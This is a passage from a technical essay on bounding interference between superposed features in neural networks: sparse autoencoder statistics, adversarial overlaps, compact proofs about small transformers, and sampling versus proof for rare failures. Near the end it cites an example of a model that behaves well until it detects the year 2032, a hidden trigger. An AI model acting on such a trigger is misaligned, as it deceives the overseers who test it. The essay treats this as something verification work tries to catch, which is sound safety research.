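The same gap appears in the variance. If each of the 50 features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.07. If they are always active together, it is 0.5. A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies the variance by 1 + 49ρ, so even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles it. But if half of the overlaps were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the 50 terms would cancel exactly whenever the features were active together.

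The average squared overlap can't reveal such a group because the group's 50 squared overlaps add up to only 0.5. In the running example of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps in a whole row add up to about 244.

If the directions are random and unrelated to C, correlation doesn't change the average variance. The products g_ij g_il average to zero, which leaves Σ Var(x_j)/d.

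We can measure the variance without computing C, which has half a trillion distinct entries for a million features. The reading of feature i is ⟨b_i, h⟩, so its variance is b_iᵀ Σ_h b_i, where Σ_h is the d × d covariance matrix of the activations. If feature i is rare, its own value contributes almost nothing to this variance, and nearly all of it comes from interference. This includes interference from features that nobody has identified.

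### How many features are active at once

Estimates of k come from sparse autoencoders and depend heavily on how researchers train them. The directions an autoencoder learns are called latents, and they may not match the network's features. An autoencoder's L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Researchers set L0 directly in some autoencoders by fixing the number of active latents, and influence it in others by choosing how strongly to penalise activity.

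Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of autoencoders of seven types and found that the median L0 ranged from 49 to 1,383 across types. The larger figure typically exceeded the width of the layer, so those codes are hardly sparse. Zhang and Wang think the high values probably result from training settings they carried over from other models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses much sparser autoencoders for Gemma-3-27B, with an L0 between 10 and 20.

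Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that many released autoencoders fall below it. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 found the right directions. One with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit, so training favors the wrong directions when L0 is too low.

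For the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method points to an L0 of about 200, and the latents also detected known concepts best around that value. They warn that the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding an exact one. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others.

If 200 features were active in the running example, each with value 1, the typical interference would rise from 0.07 to 0.22, and Vompa's error bound for all million features would rise from 0.43 to 1.37. The guarantee would then be useless even if the directions were perfectly random.

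### Unequal frequencies

Some latents are active too often to count as sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Some of these latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track part of speech. When they removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, almost no frequent latents appeared. The high frequency therefore comes from the model's activations, not just from autoencoder training.

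Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair encodes one quantity that can be positive or negative, so whether feature values have signs depends partly on how the autoencoder represents them.

Other measurements show a similar imbalance between frequent and rare latents. In Zhang and Wang's autoencoders, the ten most frequent latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. This share was usually higher at lower L0, so it depends on the sparsity setting. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports frequencies from 0.5% to 46.5% among 258 latents of a driving model, after excluding the rarest latents and one that was active on more than half of the scenes.

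In *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), the frequency of image latents falls roughly as a power of their rank, with exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven datasets. For words in text, the exponent is about 1. If features in a language model followed the same law as words, the thousand most frequent of a million features would account for about half of all activations. Typical interference would then depend mostly on overlaps with those thousand features.

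The true frequencies remain unknown, however. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out that an autoencoder may use many latents to cover one common multidimensional feature and so miss rare ones. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They couldn't determine whether this happens in real models.

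### Unequal magnitudes

Magnitudes vary even more. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They measured this share directly from the activations, so it doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

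In GPT-2, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance, so a readout in a random direction receives, on average, 32 times as much variance from it as from all other directions combined. This violates the assumption that values have a common limit, but it is easy to correct. Making the readouts perpendicular to the dominant direction removes its contribution and uses up only one dimension. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token position is nearly enough, since it reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without that position.

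An autoencoder's training objective affects how it divides this direction among its latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on large values, the proportion of these latents that matched rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 barely changed. Two autoencoders with the same L0 can therefore differ in which latents are strongly active.

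Values also differ among ordinary features. Vompa reports that latent values fall off steeply from the strongest to the weakest in language models, and less steeply in vision models. Suppose that 200 features are active with values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares add up to 1.64, so the error bound in the running example falls from 1.37 to about 0.12. But the bound guarantees detection only for the four strongest features, because only their values are more than twice this error.

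### Which features occur together

Latents that occur together form recognisable groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much knowing whether one latent is active reveals about whether another is. It keeps the most strongly related 1% of pairs and finds 814 groups of at least four latents. The number of groups depends on that cutoff, which applies however weak the relations are. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links latents that are active in the same sentences of a textbook, and the resulting map matches the book's chapters and subchapters.

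These groups are strong evidence against independence, but they don't show how the network arranges the corresponding directions. An autoencoder can itself create a link between overlap and co-occurrence. In another experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five features had perpendicular directions, and two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. When L0 was 1.8 instead of 2, the latents for those four all included part of the first feature's direction, so the latents overlapped even though the features didn't.

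To study the link without an autoencoder's errors, we need a network whose features we already know. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each of the 10,000 words is a feature with value 0 or 1, and we can read its direction from the weights.

The networks gave related words similar directions. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" pointed towards the months it tends to appear with. The large overlaps were therefore between features that occur together. This arrangement makes g_iᵀ C g_i larger than it would be for random directions and breaks the independence between dictionary and inputs that Vompa's theorem requires.

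### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that this interference can improve the reconstruction. If "Christmas" and "December" always occurred together, a network could write both along the same direction, with length 1/√2 instead of 1. The tied readout of "Christmas" would then receive 1/2 from its own feature and 1/2 from "December", giving the correct value of 1. If both lengths were 1, the readout would return 2.

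This also works for larger groups. If the covariance matrix C has rank at most d, a linear network can make its Gram matrix a projection P onto the d-dimensional subspace in which the centred feature values vary. The interference on feature i is then exactly (1 − P_ii)x_i, the part of the signal that the feature's own shortened direction doesn't supply. The squared lengths of the directions add up to d, compared with m if every direction has length 1, so weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours this solution.

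To see when interference is an error, let r_i be the full row of overlaps, including g_ii, and let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. After a bias corrects the average, the mean squared error of the reading is

(r_i − e_i)ᵀ C (r_i − e_i)

Shi and colleagues give the sum of this expression over all features. When g_ii = 1, the expression for feature i equals g_iᵀ C g_i, so all the remaining interference is error. When g_ii is smaller, interference that rises and falls with x_i can make up the difference. Even when g_ii = 1, positive interference can help a threshold detect a feature that is present, although it makes the estimated value less accurate.

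Prieto and colleagues' network relied heavily on surrounding words to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It barely recovered the word when no other word was active, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed the false signal.

Networks don't represent all features this way. At a width of 800, the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Clusters of related words were clearest in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay. In the earlier toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features that rarely occur together tended to share a subspace, where their overlaps seldom do harm. Correlated features sometimes merged into one. Prieto and colleagues have no complete rule for when each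 arrangement appears, and their networks are much simpler than language models.

The benefit depends on features appearing in familiar combinations. In the two-word example, a text with "Christmas" but not "December" gives both words a reading of 1/2. Vompa makes a similar point with "Christmas in July", where the network has to recover the features without their usual context.

### Inputs that are chosen or unfamiliar

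A bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over natural inputs still allows a set F of failing inputs with total probability up to δ. An adversary can search for a member of F and use it every time, so the failure rate can be 100% however small δ is. In the running example, 20 features typically cause interference of 0.07, but 20 chosen by an adversary can cause about 1.35.

A change in the input distribution can have a similar effect. The limit Mδ for weights that depart from randomness also applies here, with M now the largest factor by which any set of inputs becomes more likely. If texts about Christmas in July make up one in a million of the original inputs, and someone then uses the network only on such texts, M is at least a million. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% with this limit then requires δ to be at most 10⁻⁸. If the new inputs contain combinations of active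 features that never occurred before, no finite M exists and the old bound gives no guarantee.

Experiments suggest that adversaries can exploit overlaps. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes. The small input changes that caused errors closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. Attacks also transferred more often between models with similar overlaps. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own perpendicular direction, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

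Stevinson and colleagues found related patterns in image classifiers. They conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause this vulnerability, since adversarial examples can have other causes. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks, partly because methods of estimating the number of features give conflicting results for networks trained to resist attacks.

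*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attack can make small changes to many overlapping features that add up to a large change in one reading. For linear readouts, a uniform guarantee for k-sparse inputs covers many of these cases too, even though more than k features are active. Any list of values between −1 and 1 whose absolute values add up to at most k is a weighted average of lists with k entries of ±1 and zeros elsewhere. The readout error is linear in the values, so if it is below ε for all those sparse lists, it is also below ε for their average. For example, a thousand features with value 0.01 cause no more error than the worst set of ten features with value 1.

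We can also bound the effect of an attack without knowing the features. If the attack changes the activations by a vector of length r, a readout of length 1 changes by at most r. Bounding r is difficult because earlier layers can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the activations.

### Which bounds survive

If features are correlated only within known groups, we can treat each group's total contribution as one term. These totals are independent, so the Bernstein and Chernoff bounds still apply, but with larger terms. Suppose the million features in the running example form groups of five that are always active together, with 20 features still active on average. If the directions are random, the variance stays the same, but the Chernoff bound on the error rises from 0.50 to about 0.64. For groups of 50, it is about 1.17. The tail is heavier because all the features in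 a group become active at once, even though their directions are unrelated.

Bernstein's bound requires a limit on the size of every term, so it doesn't apply directly when feature magnitudes can be arbitrarily large. We can still use it if we choose a cutoff for the magnitudes and add the probability that any of them exceeds the cutoff to the failure probability. Chebyshev's inequality requires no cutoff if the variance is finite.

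If the distribution is unknown but we can sample from it, we can test the readouts directly. If 100,000 independent samples show no failures, we can be 99% confident that fewer than one input in 20,000 fails. This bound does not apply to inputs from another distribution.

| What goes wrong | Bounds that still hold | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within known groups | Chebyshev with g_iᵀ C g_i; Bernstein and Chernoff with one term per group | Covariances for Chebyshev; independent groups for the others |
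| Heavy-tailed magnitudes | Chebyshev; Bernstein with a cutoff; Vompa's bound with Σ x_j² in place of k | Finite variance; a small chance of exceeding the cutoff; random directions unrelated to the values |
| Unknown distribution | Vompa's bound; failure rates estimated from samples; uniform guarantees | Random directions unrelated to the inputs; representative samples; limits on the feature values |
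| An adversary who knows the weights | Coherence bound and other uniform guarantees | Values between −1 and 1 whose absolute values add up to at most k |

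## Using the bounds in proofs about a network

An interference bound limits the error in reading a feature, but a proof about a network has to say something about its outputs. Compact proofs try to get there from the weights. The theorems of Gross and colleagues all have the form

average score of the network over D ≥ b

where D is a distribution of inputs with their correct answers. The score is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

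Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program, given the weights of any network of the right type, returns a number no larger than that network's accuracy. The second is a run of the program on the actual weights, which gives the lower bound b. The record of this run is much longer than the general argument, so the number of operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

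Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof. A proof that ignores the weights is very short and can only give b = 0. A proof of intermediate length has to replace part of the network with a simpler description and bound the error this causes.

Gross and colleagues bound the error by pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the part of a network that they consider unimportant with zeros or averages, and test whether the network still works. In a pessimal ablation, they use the values that do the most damage. If the correct answer leads by 3 in the explained part of the network, and the rest can change that lead by at most 2, the network's answer is still correct. The coherence bound kμ is a pessimal ablation of interference, since it gives every overlap the largest possible size and the most harmful sign.

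### Proofs about 151 small transformers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give more attention to larger numbers and to copy the number they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one.

The experiment compared 102 proof strategies. One runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. Another uses a convexity argument, which shows that the network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers. The computation this proof requires grows as the cube of the number of possible tokens. The other 100 strategies avoid this cubic growth by bounding parts of the network separately.

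| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 0.702 |
| Subcubic, with low-rank attention scores | 4 million | 0.675 |
| Subcubic, also with a low-rank direct path | 2 million | 0.610 |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2 million | 0.316 |

*Averages over the 151 networks. The last three proofs save operations only when there are more tokens.*

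The shorter proofs scale well. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average. Proofs of the same type gave tighter bounds when they described the network more accurately, that is, when its attention scores were closer to the simple pattern that the proof assumes.

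### Errors without visible structure

The drop from 0.70 to about 0.3 comes from errors that are small in the network but have large bounds in the proof. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, which is the product of four matrices. The table's largest component has a singular value of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next. Removing the largest components from each of the four matrices leaves four small remainders that look like noise. The proof then needs a bound on how much the product of these remainders can change the difference between two scores in the same row.

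| How the proof bounds the change | Result for the main network |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 (exact) |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 |
| Row differences, without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes very little compute. But multiplying the norms of the four remainders assumes that each matrix passes on the errors of the previous one at full strength. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and cite the error correction of Hänni and colleagues in randomly initialised networks as an example.

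The gap resembles the one between k and √k. If two matrices have independent random entries, the Frobenius norm of their product is typically the product of their norms divided by √d, where d is the dimension they share. This product involves three multiplications through 32 dimensions, so random remainders would reduce the norm by a factor of 32^(3/2), or 181. The product of the four norms is 1,932, which gives an estimate of 10.7, compared with an actual norm of about 12.

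Treating the remainders as random predicts the overall size of the error well, while the worst-case bound is 160 times too high. But the remainders are not exactly random. In this network, the error that matters to the proof is about four standard deviations worse than with random replacements, probably because training made some numbers more important than others.

### Networks with MLP layers

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral of trigonometric functions, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under the curve. This let them bound the layer's error on all inputs in time proportional to the number of neurons.

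For the four main frequencies in the network, the relative error was 0.03 to 0.05, but the proved bounds were 0.48 to 0.70. These bounds are still informative, because a relative error of 1 would mean that the approximation explains nothing. Part of the gap arises because errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too dense in one region and too sparse in the next, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

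Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) wrote compact proofs for networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*). A more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound without making the proof longer.

All these proofs required people to work out the algorithm by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to build proofs from learned features instead. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but a single list of latents reconstructs the activations of many layers. If e_l is the bound on the reconstruction error at layer l, then

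e_l ≤ K_l e_(l−1) + T_l

where K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two activation vectors, and T_l is the error from computing the layer's output one feature at a time.

In MLP layers, T_l contains an interference term. For each neuron, the proof keeps the feature that contributes most and adds up the absolute contributions of all the others. In a small story-writing model, the largest contribution was on average only 30% of the total. Penalising the other contributions during crosscoder training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

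A √k bound would help here. The crosscoder used about 20 latents per input. If the remaining 70% came from 19 equal contributions, their sum would be 2.3 times the largest contribution in the worst case, but typically about half of it if the signs were random. Whether a proof can use the smaller number depends on what is random.

### Probability over inputs

A tail bound for fixed weights and random inputs fits directly into the theorem of Gross and colleagues. Suppose we can show that the network answers correctly whenever all the readings it relies on are within ε of their true values. If the probability of a larger error is at most δ, then

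accuracy ≥ 1 − δ

This is a proof, and the union bound extends it to several layers. To bound a loss instead of accuracy, we also need an upper bound on the loss when the network fails.

The hard part is proving that the inputs have the assumed distribution. In the task with four numbers, D is uniform by definition, so the numbers in different positions are exactly independent. In later layers, all the features depend on the same input, so we would have to prove that they are independent or bound how far they are from independence.

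For natural text, D has no simple definition. We could define it as the uniform distribution over a finite dataset, so that the frequencies and covariances of the features have exact values. But computing them means running the network on the whole dataset, which already gives the exact accuracy. Estimating them from a sample takes less computation, but then the conclusion is no longer certain.

### Probability over weights

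Vompa's theorem is about random dictionaries, so it proves nothing about any particular trained network, but its bound can still be a reasonable basis for an estimate. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case ablations with heuristic guarantees about typical cases, and cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022). The presumption is that quantities are unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. New information can change an estimate made this way, but it can't invalidate a valid proof.

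To estimate the variance of the interference, we would start by assuming that the cross terms cancel, which leaves Σ g_ij² Var(x_j). If someone then points out that "Christmas" and "December" occur together and overlap with the same readout, we add their covariance term. Each correction improves the estimate but doesn't make it a bound, because we don't know which important terms are still missing.

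The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to make such estimates more accurate than those from random sampling. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for predicting the average output of a randomly initialised MLP when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The method doesn't run the network, but for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. A related post, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describes methods that compete with sampling on random versions of several counting problems.

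These results are for random networks, so they don't establish what happens after training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what the programme still needs, including ways to identify structure that training adds to the weights and to handle real-world input distributions, neither of which interference bounds provide.

Independence can fail even when the weights are random. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the outputs of wide random networks are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions, and so does a ReLU shifted down by a constant. An ordinary ReLU does not, because its outputs are never negative and so have a positive average, similar to the offset from nonnegative features.

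### Probability over the checker's own choices

The randomness can also come from the person or program that checks the network. The result is a statistical certificate, which is wrong with a known small probability. Calculating this probability requires no assumptions about the weights or about which features are active together. The checker only needs a good source of random numbers that nobody could predict when preparing the network or the proof.

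Testing a network on random inputs from D is the simplest example, but a checker can also use random choices to verify calculations about the weights. Suppose a proof includes a matrix S that is supposed to equal AAᵀ. The checker can choose a vector r of random signs and compare Sr with A(Aᵀr) instead of repeating the full multiplication. If S is wrong, the test detects this with probability at least one half, so a wrong matrix passes 30 independent tests with probability below one in a billion. This method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, needs exact arithmetic because rounding would make even a correct matrix fail.

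Random checks are much less effective at ruling out rare exceptions. If a checker samples a billion pairs from a dictionary of a million features and finds no overlap above 0.1, the 99% confidence bound still allows about 2,300 of the half-trillion pairs to exceed 0.1.

### The cost of checking

The table shows how much computation it takes to find the quantities used in the tail bounds for fixed weights. For comparison, Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, performs about 7 billion multiplications for each token. Its width is 4,096, as in the running example.

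| Quantity, for one layer | Order of cost | Operations in the running example | Tokens the model could process instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the overlaps in every row | m·d | 8 billion | 1 |
| Every overlap of 100 chosen readouts | 100·m·d | 410 billion | 59 |
| Sum of squared overlaps in every row | m·d² | 34 trillion | 4,800 |
| Every overlap, including the largest | m²·d | 4,100 trillion | 585,000 |

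The sums of squares take little computation because we can compute them as b_iᵀ(AAᵀ)b_i, without the individual overlaps, and AAᵀ has only d rows and columns. Random checks with Freivalds' algorithm would reduce this computation by a factor of about 70, if the proof includes the matrix products. The proof can include them because its length counts only the computation needed to verify it, not the computation needed to find it.

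There is no such shortcut for the largest overlap, which seems to require comparing all the pairs. Sums of higher powers of the overlaps would bound it, as in Alon's argument. But even for fourth powers, the matrix that replaces AAᵀ has 8.4 million rows, and using it would take more computation than calculating every overlap.

The sums of squares are enough only for Chebyshev's inequality, which is useless for a million features. Computing the Chernoff bound of 0.50 requires every overlap.

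But a proof about one behaviour may need only a few features. For 100 readouts, the Chernoff bound is about 0.34, and computing the overlaps takes less work than running the model on 60 tokens. The hard part is then proving that the behaviour depends on no other features.

The check that takes the most operations is computing every overlap in one layer. Processing a trillion tokens by brute force would take 1.7 million times as many.

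### Why not test the network on random inputs?

Sampling is a much stronger alternative to proof than brute force is. About 23,000 random inputs are enough to bound a network's accuracy from below to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This works for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of its features. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the accuracy of their networks that take 20 numbers as input. The estimate averaged 0.995, while the cubic proof guaranteed 0.884.

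We can also compare a proof that computes every overlap in a layer with testing that uses the same amount of compute. If the model processes 585,000 independently chosen tokens without a failure, its failure rate is below about one in 127,000, with 99% confidence. The proof has to establish a lower rate than this to be worth the effort.

Interference bounds have the greatest advantage over sampling when failures are very rare. If a failure would be catastrophic, a rate of one in a million may be too high, and the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* points out that sampling is an extremely slow way to estimate such rates. In the running example, the Chernoff bound shows that the probability of one chosen reading being off by more than 0.50 is at most one in 100 million. Confirming that rate by sampling would take about 460 million inputs without a failure. The bound requires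 only the overlaps in one row, and calculating them takes less computation than processing a single token.

But a bound this small relies on equally strong assumptions about the inputs. Suppose that one input in ten million comes from an unusual source, where 50 related features are always active together and cause a failure. The actual failure rate would then be ten times the stated bound, and a million samples would probably include no such input. We therefore can't use ordinary sampling to verify independence as precisely as the bound requires.

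Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures also matter because they can become common when the inputs change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. An interference bound would not rule this out, because it covers accidental errors in reading features, and the model might read the year correctly and then misbehave. A proof would also have to show what the network does when it reads features correctly.

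Hilton's team tested several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Methods that extrapolate from the model's activations did better than plain sampling. The best method was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having done so.

Interference bounds may also explain why a network works. A test gives the failure rate, while the terms of a Chernoff bound show which features contribute most to the risk. If those features become more common, we can recalculate the bound with the new frequencies without retesting the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four approaches to interpretability and considers compact proofs promising because they account for many qualities of a good explanation, such as accuracy and simplicity.

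### The part of the activations that features leave out

Any dictionary and any estimate of the feature values give an exact equation

h = Ax + r

where r is the residual, the part of the activations that the features leave out. A proof can therefore use an imperfect dictionary, as long as it includes the residual. The reading of feature i then has an additional error of ⟨b_i, r⟩, which can be as large as the length of b_i times the length of r.

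This worst case is often too large. With 20 active features of value 1, the activation vector has length about 4.5. If the residual accounts for 10% of its squared length, r has length 1.4 and could change a tied reading by that much. If r pointed in a random direction, the change would typically be only 0.02. The problem of structureless errors therefore recurs in the proof, even with an excellent bound on interference.

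Current dictionaries leave out more than this in some layers. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the performance lost by removing the first MLP layer, but only 13% of the performance lost by removing the last. The residual may also contain features that the dictionary missed. If so, its direction is not random, and it may be largest on the inputs where those features matter.

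We can bound the residual's effect on a reading without knowing what the residual contains, by measuring the average of ⟨b_i, r⟩² and applying Chebyshev's inequality. If we estimate this average from a sample, the guarantee is only statistical, and it still requires a limit on how large the residual can be on inputs outside the sample. The failure probability from Chebyshev's inequality falls only as the inverse square of the allowed error, so the residual can account for most of the total failure rate even when the interference bound is exponentially small.
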